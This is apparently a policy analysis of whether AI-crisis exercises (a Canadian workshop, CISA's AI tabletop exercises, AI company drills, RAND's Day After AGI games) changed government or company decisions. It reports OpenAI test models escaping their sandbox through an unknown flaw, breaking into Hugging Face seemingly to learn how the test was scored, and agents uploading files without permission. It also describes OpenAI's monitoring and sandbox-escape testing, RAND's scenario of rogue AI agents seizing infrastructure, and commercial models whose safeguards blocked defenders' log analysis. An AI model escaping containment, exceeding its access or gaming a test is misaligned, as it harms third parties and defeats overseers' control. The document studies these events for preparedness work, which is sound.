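The closest match to the workshop's main concern appeared in the budget of 5 November 2026. The government said it was exploring a Technology Stability Board, which would check whether advanced AI models are safe and whether people can keep control of them (BetaKit, *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?*, 2026). This resembles the recommendation to assess the most dangerous systems before anyone builds them, though the board might assess only finished models. The budget came nineteen months after the workshop, and no public document links the two. The government had also committed only to exploring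 the idea, so there was no board yet to credit to the workshop.

Most of the new security money went to areas other than AI. The introduction to the budget's security chapter, the Government of Canada's *Chapter 5* (2026), describes the largest increase in defence spending since the Second World War and mentions AI in one clause. The conservative news site Juno News reports in *BUDGET* (2026) that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service would receive $6 billion over ten years, for stated purposes that include a wider presence and less dependence on foreign partners.

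### What the critics found missing

Several security specialists thought the strategy covered little of what the workshop had been about. Eom (2026), in *AI for All, Security for Whom?*, called it an accomplished industrial strategy and praised its preventive measures, such as evaluations of AI models, but found it "largely silent on response". The government had named no framework for a major incident, such as an AI-assisted attack on financial markets or a tampered model inside critical infrastructure. It had given no single body the job of coordinating AI security, and had dealt with defence in one sentence. The strategy mentions monitoring and reporting AI incidents, but none of the actions listed there would create a reporting system.

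Marijan, a senior fellow at CIGI, made a related complaint about international security in *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, arguing that the government had treated AI largely as a domestic economic challenge while the United States and China were competing for strategic advantage. Marijan wanted Canada to discuss the riskiest military uses of AI with countries whose values differ from its own, much as CIGI's report had recommended cooperation between rivals.

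The Network for Strategic Analysis's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026) collected further views in August. Its editors described the strategy as silent on security and military considerations, which is too strong, because the strategy promises to work with AI companies on national security threats. Matthew da Mota, who had co-written CIGI's report on the workshop and since moved to another institute, criticised the government for treating sovereignty as a matter of chips and data centres when Canada also needed to protect the reliability of its knowledge. He did not mention the workshop. Two other contributors, Jennifer Irish and Dave McMahon, thought the strategy was a good foundation that needed sustained investment and better coordination.

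In June, before most of these criticisms appeared, the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) described security and safety as "paramount" in the strategy. Its examples were privacy and online safety laws, stronger AI safety capabilities and more secure government systems. Canadians may well care more about these measures than about superintelligence, but none of them determines who would take charge in a crisis, which was Eom's question. The proposed Technology Stability Board comes closer, although it would assess models rather than respond to incidents.

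### Other explanations for the strategy

The public consultation explains the strategy's content better than the workshop does. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, wrote in the foreword that the government had received more than 11,000 submissions and advice from a 28-member task force. The recommendations summarised in Research Money's *The Short Report* (2026) included stronger cybersecurity and national defence, protection for critical systems and human oversight. Officials could therefore have found most of the strategy's security measures in the consultation. However, the minister had a reason to credit the public, and a list of submissions does not prove that any of them changed the text. The consultation's influence is therefore hard to establish, as the workshop's is, although the government does at least say that the consultation mattered.

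Economic priorities probably explain the strategy's emphasis. The Privy Council Office had co-hosted the workshop, but Solomon was also responsible for economic development in southern Ontario, and the strategy was mainly about jobs, companies and computing power. A civil servant working on economic development could have agreed with everything in CIGI's report and still considered its subject a matter for the security agencies.

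Some officials were also worried about rapid progress before March 2025. In May 2023 the Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023), written by intelligence analysts, warned of "unexpected and unintended leaps in capability" that could take governments by surprise. If the people who organised the workshop already held this view, it may have confirmed their opinions more than it changed them.

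After the workshop, the same ideas reached the government by several routes. An official advisory group on safe and secure AI made recommendations about risks. Policy Horizons Canada, the federal foresight unit whose staff had led two of the discussion groups in Ottawa, published four scenarios of its own in *Foresight on AI* (2026). According to a House of Commons committee transcript, Members of Parliament heard from David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who had led a team at Anthropic that tested whether its AI could pursue hidden aims. He had also co-written the paper from which CIGI took the idea that people might gradually lose influence to AI. If that idea appears in a future Canadian policy, an evaluator will struggle to tell whether it came from the workshop, from Duvenaud or from the paper.

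Intelligence officials may have rewritten an assessment or an emergency plan after the workshop without telling anyone outside, and this possibility is the hardest to assess. The 2023 risk inventory was for official use only and became public because an inquiry into foreign interference published it. Eom also accepts that Canada may deliberately keep its plans for military AI classified.

AI for All does not mention the workshop, but this is weak evidence that the workshop had little effect, because officials could have used its central finding without citing it. The strategy also has no plan for much faster AI progress, the workshop's main subject, which is stronger evidence. The workshop therefore probably had little effect on the public strategy, but its public contents are little evidence of what classified plans contain.

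### Who used the exercise

Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, a contributor to the Network for Strategic Analysis, cited the exercise in arguing that AI for All was "a competent document about a narrow problem". Devlen thought the government should have named loss of control, extreme concentration of power, war between great powers and catastrophic misuse as Canadian security interests, each with a mandate and a budget. The exercise allowed Devlen to argue that the Privy Council Office had helped run a workshop on these risks and the government had then left most of them out of its strategy. Devlen also pointed out that more than thirty members of both houses of Parliament had called superintelligence a national security priority, which could also help explain any later change of policy.

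A Toronto session advertised on Meetup also used the report as its starting point. The speaker was to argue that middle powers should form a coalition against global AI risks. Both uses fit the writers' hope that the report would stimulate discussion.

Attention is the highest of the five levels that the public evidence supports. Some participants may have changed their beliefs. Several said the workshop was the first time such different people had met to discuss these subjects, and one was struck that technology people felt guilty about the risks while intelligence people simply engaged with them. But the organisers published no comparison of opinions before and after the day, so outsiders cannot tell whether participants changed their own views or only came to understand each other's better.

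Canada's National Security Strategy, which Devlen was still waiting for in August 2026, would be a better place than AI for All to look for signs that the workshop affected decisions, because the Privy Council Office's security staff are more likely to be involved in it. General warnings about AI in the strategy would be weak evidence of an effect. A plan for AGI arriving within five years, or agreed triggers for action when AI reaches certain capabilities, would be unusual enough to justify asking the strategy's drafters whether the workshop influenced them.

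## The US government's AI cyber incident exercise and the playbook that followed

In June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the US government's first exercise with companies on AI security incidents. CISA protects federal computer systems and helps the operators of power grids, water utilities and other critical infrastructure to defend theirs. It had already promised to publish a guide to AI security incidents by the end of the year, whereas Canada's Privy Council Office had no particular decision to make with the results of its workshop. CISA commissioned the exercise, ran it and wrote the guide, so nobody had to persuade a second organisation to use the results.

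### Four hours in Reston

On 13 June 2024 more than 50 AI specialists met for a four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, according to a CISA press release. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA plans cyber defence with private companies, organised it. OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir took part, as did the FBI, the National Security Agency and the departments of defence and justice. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that 15 companies took part and that the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

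CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes it as an attack in which hackers got round an AI agent that an organisation had customised to defend its email system. Some government participants had to wait until the last of the exercise's three modules to join, so that the companies could practise working with people who arrived after the incident had occurred.

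CISA wanted participants to work out what counts as an AI security incident, what information they would need to share, and how companies and government could best work together. These questions are difficult even when an AI agent that filters email lets malicious messages through. The agent's owner must first decide whether this is an attack or an ordinary error. It must then decide whether to warn the developer of the underlying model, whose other customers may be exposed to the same trick, and how much of its employees' email to hand over as evidence. If officials become involved late, someone must also decide which of them to inform.

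Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* that the exercise helped CISA find out whom to contact in the companies when an AI incident happens, and helped the companies find out whom to contact in government. This is a small change of belief, the second of the five levels, but a useful one in an emergency.

CISA held a second exercise later in the year, hosted by the AI company Scale AI. Participants tested a draft of the guide, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. They included infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their operations. About 150 specialists attended the two events, so the second was probably about twice as large as the first. CISA later released the first scenario, which companies can reuse in their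 own exercises.

### A playbook promised in advance

The guide was a playbook, which in cybersecurity usually means a document that sets out who does what during an incident. CISA planned it before either exercise took place. In an undated Q&A about its AI roadmap, CISA wrote that it "will be conducting" tabletop exercises in 2024, that members of the JCDC's AI group would comment on a draft in light of those exercises, and that it planned to publish the playbook late that year. The roadmap included work that President Biden had ordered in October 2023. CISA's *Extending the Breadth and Depth of our Partnerships*, which sets out the JCDC's priorities for 2024, includes reducing the risk that AI poses to critical infrastructure.

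CISA would have had to publish a playbook even if it had cancelled the exercise in Reston. In a press release the day after the exercise, a Cisco engineer called the unfinished playbook "a well-needed initiative", and the head of the security company Cranium expected it to be a critical resource.

CISA published the playbook in January 2025, slightly late. The agency uses it to guide the JCDC's partners on voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and to explain what it may do with that information. In CISA's announcement, its director, Jen Easterly, said that the specialists at the two exercises had "shaped" the playbook, and the agency added that the scenarios had "helped refine" it. CISA thus credits the exercises with improving the playbook as a whole, but its announcement doesn't name any step or checklist that came from them.

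Such praise is almost worthless as evidence that the exercises changed the playbook. CISA had announced from the start that the exercises would feed into it, and would have looked careless if it had not mentioned them. As with the British government's statements about Exercise Pegasus, the praise would probably have appeared either way.

The lack of an after-action report makes the problem worse. On its page about the exercises, CISA promises to put the lessons into the playbook and offers the first scenario, but it doesn't describe what the participants got wrong. A playbook is a set of instructions, and CISA has no reason to mention in it whether participants in the June exercise already knew them.

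### Shaping the text without causing it

An exercise can influence a document that would have been written anyway. Measuring this influence would require comparing the text before and after the exercise, and CISA must have had the versions needed, because participants in the second exercise worked from a draft. But a simple comparison would overstate the exercise's effect. Members of the JCDC's AI group were also due to meet regularly and comment on the draft, so many of the same people could have suggested the same changes without the exercise.

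Suppose, with invented numbers, the draft playbook had a checklist of 20 questions for companies reporting an incident, and the final version had 26. If four of the six new questions had already appeared in written comments before the exercise, the exercise can have caused at most two of the additions.

The playbook's title changed twice in public documents. In the early questions and answers it was an "AI incident response playbook". By the day after the first exercise it was the "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook", and CISA published it as the "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook". The first change almost certainly came too early to be a result of the exercise, since companies had used the new name in statements for the next day's press release. The second came after the exercise, and perhaps late, because Cisco's engineer still used the old name in the January announcement.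 Before the second change, participants may have persuaded CISA that companies needed to cooperate before an incident as well as during one, or an editor may have wanted a shorter title.

A participant's criticism is a better test because it is more specific. In *Thoughts*, Lucas praised the exercise and wanted CISA to run more, but argued that "information sharing" was too broad a problem. The companies in such a group may be one another's customers, suppliers and competitors, and a firm may tell the defence department something it would not tell the justice department. Companies might also keep quiet because they think the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, in which case another channel would not help. Lucas thought the group might need much more detailed rules about who shares what with whom.

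If CISA had acted on this, the playbook would contain different rules for a cloud provider, a security vendor and a company that merely uses AI, but the January announcement describes one guide for "AI providers, developers, and adopters". The exercises were also unlikely to lead CISA to Lucas's conclusion, since their first stated objective was to explore opportunities for sharing information. The organisers' choice of question partly determined the answer, as it did in Ottawa, where superintelligence appeared in most of the scenarios.

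Lucas also doubted that AI incidents differ much from other cyber incidents, and thought existing procedures in fields such as finance and healthcare could adapt. If that is right, a separate playbook might not have been needed, and an exercise meant to help write one was poorly suited to finding that out.

The exercises probably still changed some of the playbook's text. About 150 specialists worked through the problem, some of them with the draft, and Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* confirms that CISA used the second exercise to refine it. The exercises therefore plausibly had an effect at the third level, the planning document, and the public evidence doesn't show that the British scenarios or the Canadian workshop got that far. CISA's exercise had this effect largely because it was tied to a document CISA had already decided to write, which also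 means the exercise can't be credited with that decision.

### The people behind the playbook

A company that follows the playbook needs someone at CISA to receive its information and act on it. CISA lost more than a third of its workforce and almost all of its senior leaders after the Trump administration pushed through early retirements, buyouts and resignations, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Lawmakers Demand Answers as CISA Tries to Contain Data Leak* (2026). Its chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not found a replacement by May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). CISA was not among the first government agencies to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that officials feared would make cyberattacks much more powerful.

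An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with. Romans had named this knowledge as a gain from the exercise two years earlier. The source was anonymous, and some experts had doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts. But the claim is plausible, because the contacts companies make at a tabletop exercise are usually individuals, and companies lose those contacts when the individuals resign.

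The same source said that CISA's remaining staff seemed less free than before to work with industry or coordinate with other agencies. Others said CISA took part in White House calls about the new models but had little influence. A draft executive order on AI security circulating in May called for the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, with CISA as one of several helpers, although warning the public about such flaws had been CISA's central job.

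The agency also gave companies a reason to hesitate before sending it sensitive information. In May 2026 KrebsOnSecurity reported that a CISA contractor had published passwords and cloud access keys for the agency's systems on a public website. More than a week after the first warning, staff were still replacing the passwords and keys. Bennet (2026) reported on 13 July, in *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense*, that CISA had published what it learned from the response.

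CISA had begun to rebuild its staff by then. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reported in June that the agency was making nearly 200 job offers that month. But the administration had proposed cutting as many as 766 posts in the next budget. The acting director, Nick Andersen, had told Congress in March of a "continued flow of people out the door", partly because of a 76-day shutdown of CISA's parent department, according to MeriTalk's *Senator Wants Answers on CISA's Alleged Credentials Leak*. Even with the playbook, new recruits will need time to get to know the companies.

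### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, suffered an incident of the kind the playbook covers. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. A malicious dataset had run code on one of its machines. From there, over a weekend, the attacker collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face did not know which AI model was responsible.

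Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that kept them off the internet, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face in search of material for the test. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently more to understand how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

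In the Reston scenario, outside hackers defeated a company's AI system. In July 2026, AI agents carried out an attack without a criminal directing them, and OpenAI, the company responsible for them, had taken part in the exercise. OpenAI's head of security had said in 2024 that security "benefits immensely from transparency", and the company published a detailed account of the attack. But a company that has caused an attack has legal reasons to say little, and a playbook for voluntary sharing does not require it to say more.

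Hugging Face called in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement agencies. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike, as well as with METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's maker and promised to directly notify the owners of other services whose accounts its models had entered. Neither company mentioned CISA or the playbook in these statements. Corporate security chiefs held their own emergency meeting, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance*. Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, cited both companies' public accounts of the incident in an advisory on protecting systems.

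This silence is only weak evidence that nobody used the playbook. Companies normally share incident details with CISA in private, and the law enforcement agencies may have included the FBI, which had taken part in Reston. It is more telling that the two companies worked with each other directly and published much of what they learned, where other defenders could read it. Lucas had predicted something similar in 2024, writing that it was hard to define one protocol for sharing with everybody but easy to imagine contacting particular organisations when the need arose.

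The incident also exposed a problem that a tabletop exercise could easily miss. Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from hackers. It had to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines instead. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it. In a tabletop exercise, players only say that they would analyse the logs. A technical drill in which they had to do it might have revealed the problem within an hour.

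CISA promised in January 2025 to update the playbook regularly. If it adds Hugging Face's advice, the cause will be the break-in, not the 2024 exercises. No public document shows that an agency or company made a decision, or acted differently in an incident, because of those exercises. The highest level of effect they reached is still a change to a planning document, which they improved but which CISA would have written without them.

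The break-in itself had quicker political effects. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reported that two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, cited OpenAI's disclosure when they introduced a bill to make developers build "kill switches" for their models. Another member pointed to the incident as a reason to give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre more resources. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that "We can't run AI safety on the honor system", a fair objection to the voluntary approach that the playbook also relies on. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI.

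Most of this was still only attention and proposals. According to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026), House Democrats were signalling further investigations and new rules in early December after the agents' hacks, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

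## Exercises inside AI companies

CISA could put what it learned in Reston into its own guide, but it could only invite companies to follow it. An AI company that rehearses a crisis is in a stronger position because it both commissions the exercise and makes the decisions. It can include the people who train, secure and sell its models, along with a chief executive who could halt a training run that afternoon. However, outsiders learn very little about such exercises.

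### Planning for the day after

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 9 October, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They expected a large cyberattack that would cut people off from their banks, the internet or even power and water. It might start with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's test environment, or with a criminal finding an unexpected use for a model already on sale. The planning deals mainly with the public and political revolt that would follow.

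An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". The spokesperson added that OpenAI did not regard these scenarios as inevitable and used them to prepare for a variety of circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement doesn't specify who takes part in the exercises, how often they take place, or what has changed as a result. It also doesn't confirm that they include the political planning, which may be a separate activity.

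The spokesperson was describing scenarios in the ordinary sense, as possible futures, but many of the industry insiders who spoke to Curi were forecasting a major event within six to twelve months. This difference affects what an exercise can change. Executives who think a disaster might happen have reason to ask what would prevent it, whereas those who consider it certain may begin the exercise after it has happened. Exercise Cygnus had the same limitation because it also started late.

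### The promise of yearly drills

OpenAI once planned more demanding exercises. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models, introduced "safety drills" for fast-moving emergencies. Staff would practise default responses to foreseeable scenarios to build the organisation's "muscle memory". They would also consider whether those responses could withstand the pressures of OpenAI's business and culture. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff panel that advises the company's leaders, would call for the drills, and OpenAI recommended at least one a year.

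The commitment was fairly weak, because a yearly drill was only a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders had the final say unless the board overruled them. OpenAI listed drills under "accountability", next to independent audits, but it didn't promise to let outsiders watch a drill or to publish what went wrong.

Drills appear only in the list of changes in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company gave them a lower priority because it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards (attacking them to find weaknesses) and assessing how well they work.

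There is a reasonable case for the change. OpenAI was releasing models more often than before, and a team that drills once a year may be rehearsing with safeguards the company has since replaced. Red-teaming also produces easily measured results, such as how long an attacker needs to get a model to help with a forbidden task. But drills test the people who have to act when the safeguards fail, which red-teaming does not. Red-teamers may discover that a model can break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs, but not whether executives would postpone a valuable launch at a few hours' notice. OpenAI had wanted the 2023 drills to cover that sort of commercial pressure.

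OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European Union rules. It describes a plan for AI safety incidents, with procedures for judging how serious an incident is, notifying the right teams, investigating and reporting to the authorities. After an incident, staff may hold a retrospective "if needed". The document does not commit OpenAI to rehearsing the plan. The company may do so anyway, and the spokesperson's statement suggests that some kind of exercise continued after its priorities changed in 2025.

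The yearly recommendation was in force for about sixteen months, long enough for one or two drills, but none of the three documents records one, so it is unclear whether OpenAI held any. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own safety frameworks, so OpenAI's change of mind does not show what they do.

### Decisions that followed a real break-in

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI made several decisions of the kind a good exercise might lead to, but it attributed them mostly to real events, above all its own models' break-in at Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's pauses and new monitoring, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its later restrictions on training. OpenAI also adopted rules for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI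 misalignment incidents* (The Indian Express).

| What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume | The break-in |
| Paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | The break-in, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability |
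| Required monitoring whenever Astra used tools | Its own finding on 7 August that Astra might have this ability |
| Set up rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, and published six new cases | The lack of an industry standard |
| Began training frontier models with no live internet access | The limits of current alignment, monitoring and internet security |

OpenAI carried out most of these decisions within weeks, and estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the models it covered. The company can clearly act quickly when its leaders are convinced, but an attack and a test result convinced them, rather than a scenario exercise.

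OpenAI did not credit any exercise in its August account. It had some reason to mention drills that had helped, because critics had accused it of telling the public too late about its agents' misbehaviour. But mentioning them would also have led people to ask why the drills hadn't prevented the break-in. It therefore remains possible that staff paused the research clusters faster because they had practised.

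One written scenario did come close to what happened. In one of the two worked examples that end OpenAI's 2023 framework, staff find a better way of prompting a model and forecast that the next one will reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months. They ask for a fast-track review, the advisory group and the chief executive agree, the board does not object, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has safeguards in place. Less than three years later, OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra. It kept many Astra workloads on hold but let those that met its strictest security requirements go ahead.

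The example probably deserves little credit for this. OpenAI's 2025 rules, which dropped the worked examples, already required it to halt development of a model with critical abilities until it had specified good enough safeguards. Everyone in the story also agrees at every step, so staff who read it would learn who has to approve a halt, but not what to do if the chief executive refused. A drill in which someone played a reluctant chief executive could have covered that.

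OpenAI could easily rehearse its response to alarms from its new monitoring system. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI said that by November it was also having teams of its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes. Those attempts test the containment, but the 30-minute rule depends on tired people being willing to stop a colleague's expensive experiment.

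### Teaching Congress

Curi reports that the political planning includes red-teaming for worst cases but focuses mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress". Executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to shape the laws that American leaders will turn to after the first catastrophe. If so, they hope to influence legislators' decisions, and the company loses the advantage of being both commissioner and decision-maker. Shell's planners were in a similar position when they travelled to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries.

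Preparing legislators before a crisis could do some good. Parliaments in a crisis tend to use whatever text is ready, and Britain based its Coronavirus Act on a draft law completed after Exercise Cygnus. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the House of Representatives quickly proposed compulsory "kill switches" for advanced AI, but Curi notes that experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. Members who had discussed the problem with engineers beforehand might write a more workable bill.

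The companies also have an interest in the result. According to Curi, the planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move fast to shut down AI and run into difficulties. Congress might lack the expertise, a slowdown in building data centres could hurt a fragile economy, and people have already downloaded models that could cause harm. These points may all be true, but each is also an argument against a shutdown. Executives who start from these assumptions are likely to conclude that they should talk Congress out of one. A fairer exercise would include a future in which the government halts the most advanced systems and the halt works.

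It is also doubtful that the planning caused the lobbying. Both companies were already briefing Congress in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI said it had held several briefings with Senate and House committees in a single week, and Anthropic described its briefings as part of an "ongoing engagement". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that by August the industry's leaders were promoting many rival blueprints in Washington and disagreed about whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it.

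They also didn't need an exercise to imagine the government intervening, because in June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards.

One of OpenAI's own proposals can again be traced to a real event. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to require AI developers, and the businesses that run or use their models, to secure the systems they control. It bases the case for stronger standards on its investigations of the Hugging Face break-in and other misbehaviour by its models. An exercise may still have affected the wording or which committee OpenAI approached first, but only someone with the drafts could tell.

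### Quick to act, hard to check

There is good reason to expect exercises inside AI companies to change more than most government ones. If a company stages a false alarm at three in the morning, the engineer on call might discover that she has no permission to pause another team's training run. The head of infrastructure, who is watching, could give her that permission the same night. The exercise would then have led to an action, the fifth level of effect, without anyone writing a report or asking a minister for money. By contrast, most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus had not been fully implemented when Covid-19 arrived, partly because the work depended on several departments.

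But the company could hold the same drill, find the same fault and leave it alone because the other team didn't want outsiders stopping its runs. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the fault had been fixed. The people who commissioned the drill would also judge whether its lessons mattered, and no public inquiry would demand the files later. OpenAI has some internal checks. Under its 2025 framework, the company's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it, but a board committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision. It is not public whether the committee has ever asked about a drill.

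OpenAI's decision to give drills a lower priority is slight evidence for the sceptical view, because the company would probably have been slower to do so if drills had exposed serious faults. However, it may simply have found red-teaming more useful.

The public evidence clearly shows only that the exercises have reached the first level, attention, because executives and staff spend time on them. Curi's report gives some support for the third level, a plan, since the executives seem to have settled on educating Congress. But the report relies largely on unnamed insiders, and the companies' briefings began before it appeared. No public document links an exercise to a changed incident procedure, a paused test or a new position at any of these companies.

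A company could make such links visible without revealing its defences by publishing the date of each drill, the general type of scenario, the number of faults staff found and the number they had fixed six months later. OpenAI has already published cases in which its agents uploaded files to the internet without permission, which is more embarrassing than reporting that an engineer lacked the right access during a drill.

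## Research groups' games for officials: RAND's Day After AGI and Intelligence Rising

Unlike AI companies, research groups publish what happened in their exercises, sometimes at length, but they cannot carry out the recommendations, because only governments and companies can change the laws, budgets and products concerned. Two series are unusually well documented. One is the Day After AGI games from RAND, an American non-profit research institute that has advised the US government for decades, and the other is Intelligence Rising, which began among researchers in Oxford and Cambridge.

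### A crisis in two hours

RAND designed its game to be easy to stage. It lasts two hours, usually has 10 to 16 players, and requires no preparation from them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the players form the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. Each player takes on the duties of a post, such as secretary of state, but does not have to imitate the person who holds it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.

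An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. The players ask questions, agree on their goals, debate options that their fictional staff have drawn up, and recommend a course to the president. In the second turn, set later, the situation has usually worsened and the players advise the president again. The facilitator then asks what they now think of their first recommendation. Some groups finish by discussing what the government could have done earlier to prevent the crisis.

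A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND's analysts then search the notes for the questions the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans, or playbooks, they wished somebody had written. This is meant to let the government start now on whatever the players lacked.

### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency game four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first briefing, players learn of a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries have suffered similar attacks, and intelligence agencies do not know who is responsible.

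All four groups argued about who was responsible, because each answer called for a different response. If China had attacked, the players saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. Since a president can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, the players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. They also wanted to switch off the riskiest machines, but doubted that the government knew which ones they were or had the means to do it.

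In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals. Every group looked for a way to strike back, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Every group also thought that a back channel to China about rogue AI would have to exist before such a crisis. Players in two groups disagreed about the public's role. Some wanted civil defence in which citizens might destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

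Smith and colleagues turned these discussions into a list of seven capabilities and five playbooks. They single out three priorities: the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, sturdier critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. All three are sensible, but an official would struggle to turn the list into a budget because RAND's players, unlike the experts in the freight workshops, did not have to divide 100 points among rival investments. The scenario also shaped the list. The designers withheld the attacker's identity, and the players then asked for better ways to identify attackers.

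The published findings describe what players debated and wanted across the four runs but leave out what each group finally advised the president, so readers cannot judge whether any group's advice improved between the first turn and the second.

In other scenarios, the players' advice seems to have depended heavily on what they already believed. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six games in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has already built AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. The results are useful for mapping the disagreement,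 but they give little reason to think that two hours of play resolved it.

### Who plays and who pays

According to Girven, one of the RAND researchers responsible for the series, RAND had run 52 games with nine scenarios by the time it published its first after-action report in October 2025, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per game, that is roughly 700 player seats, or 13 to 14 per game. *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the web page of the RAND team that runs the games, now puts the total at "hundreds".

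Three later reports cover more games in the series. One covers 26 games about losing social, economic or technical control, which RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026. Another covers 26 games about economic disruption that ended in May 2026. The third covers 17 games that RAND held in Europe, or with European scenarios, between October 2025 and February 2026. The first two reports both draw on a scenario called Business and Civil Society and may count some of the same games, so these figures cannot simply be added together. RAND has also built a separate game about relations between states, which it describes in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025).

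Few of these games were commissioned. RAND started the work itself and funded it from its own income and gifts. Donors to the Robot Insurgency report include Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, all of whom have supported other work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and it paid for some later reports without earmarked gifts. This independence lets RAND choose subjects that a ministry might avoid, such as a government's failure to control a company it has subsidised, but it also means that no official has to respond to the report.

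Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency games, 17 were current or former US government officials, 11 of them in the last game. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND invited serving officials, including political appointees and civil servants from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments, but it does not report how many of the 17 were in office at the time. Players in the seven games in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers.

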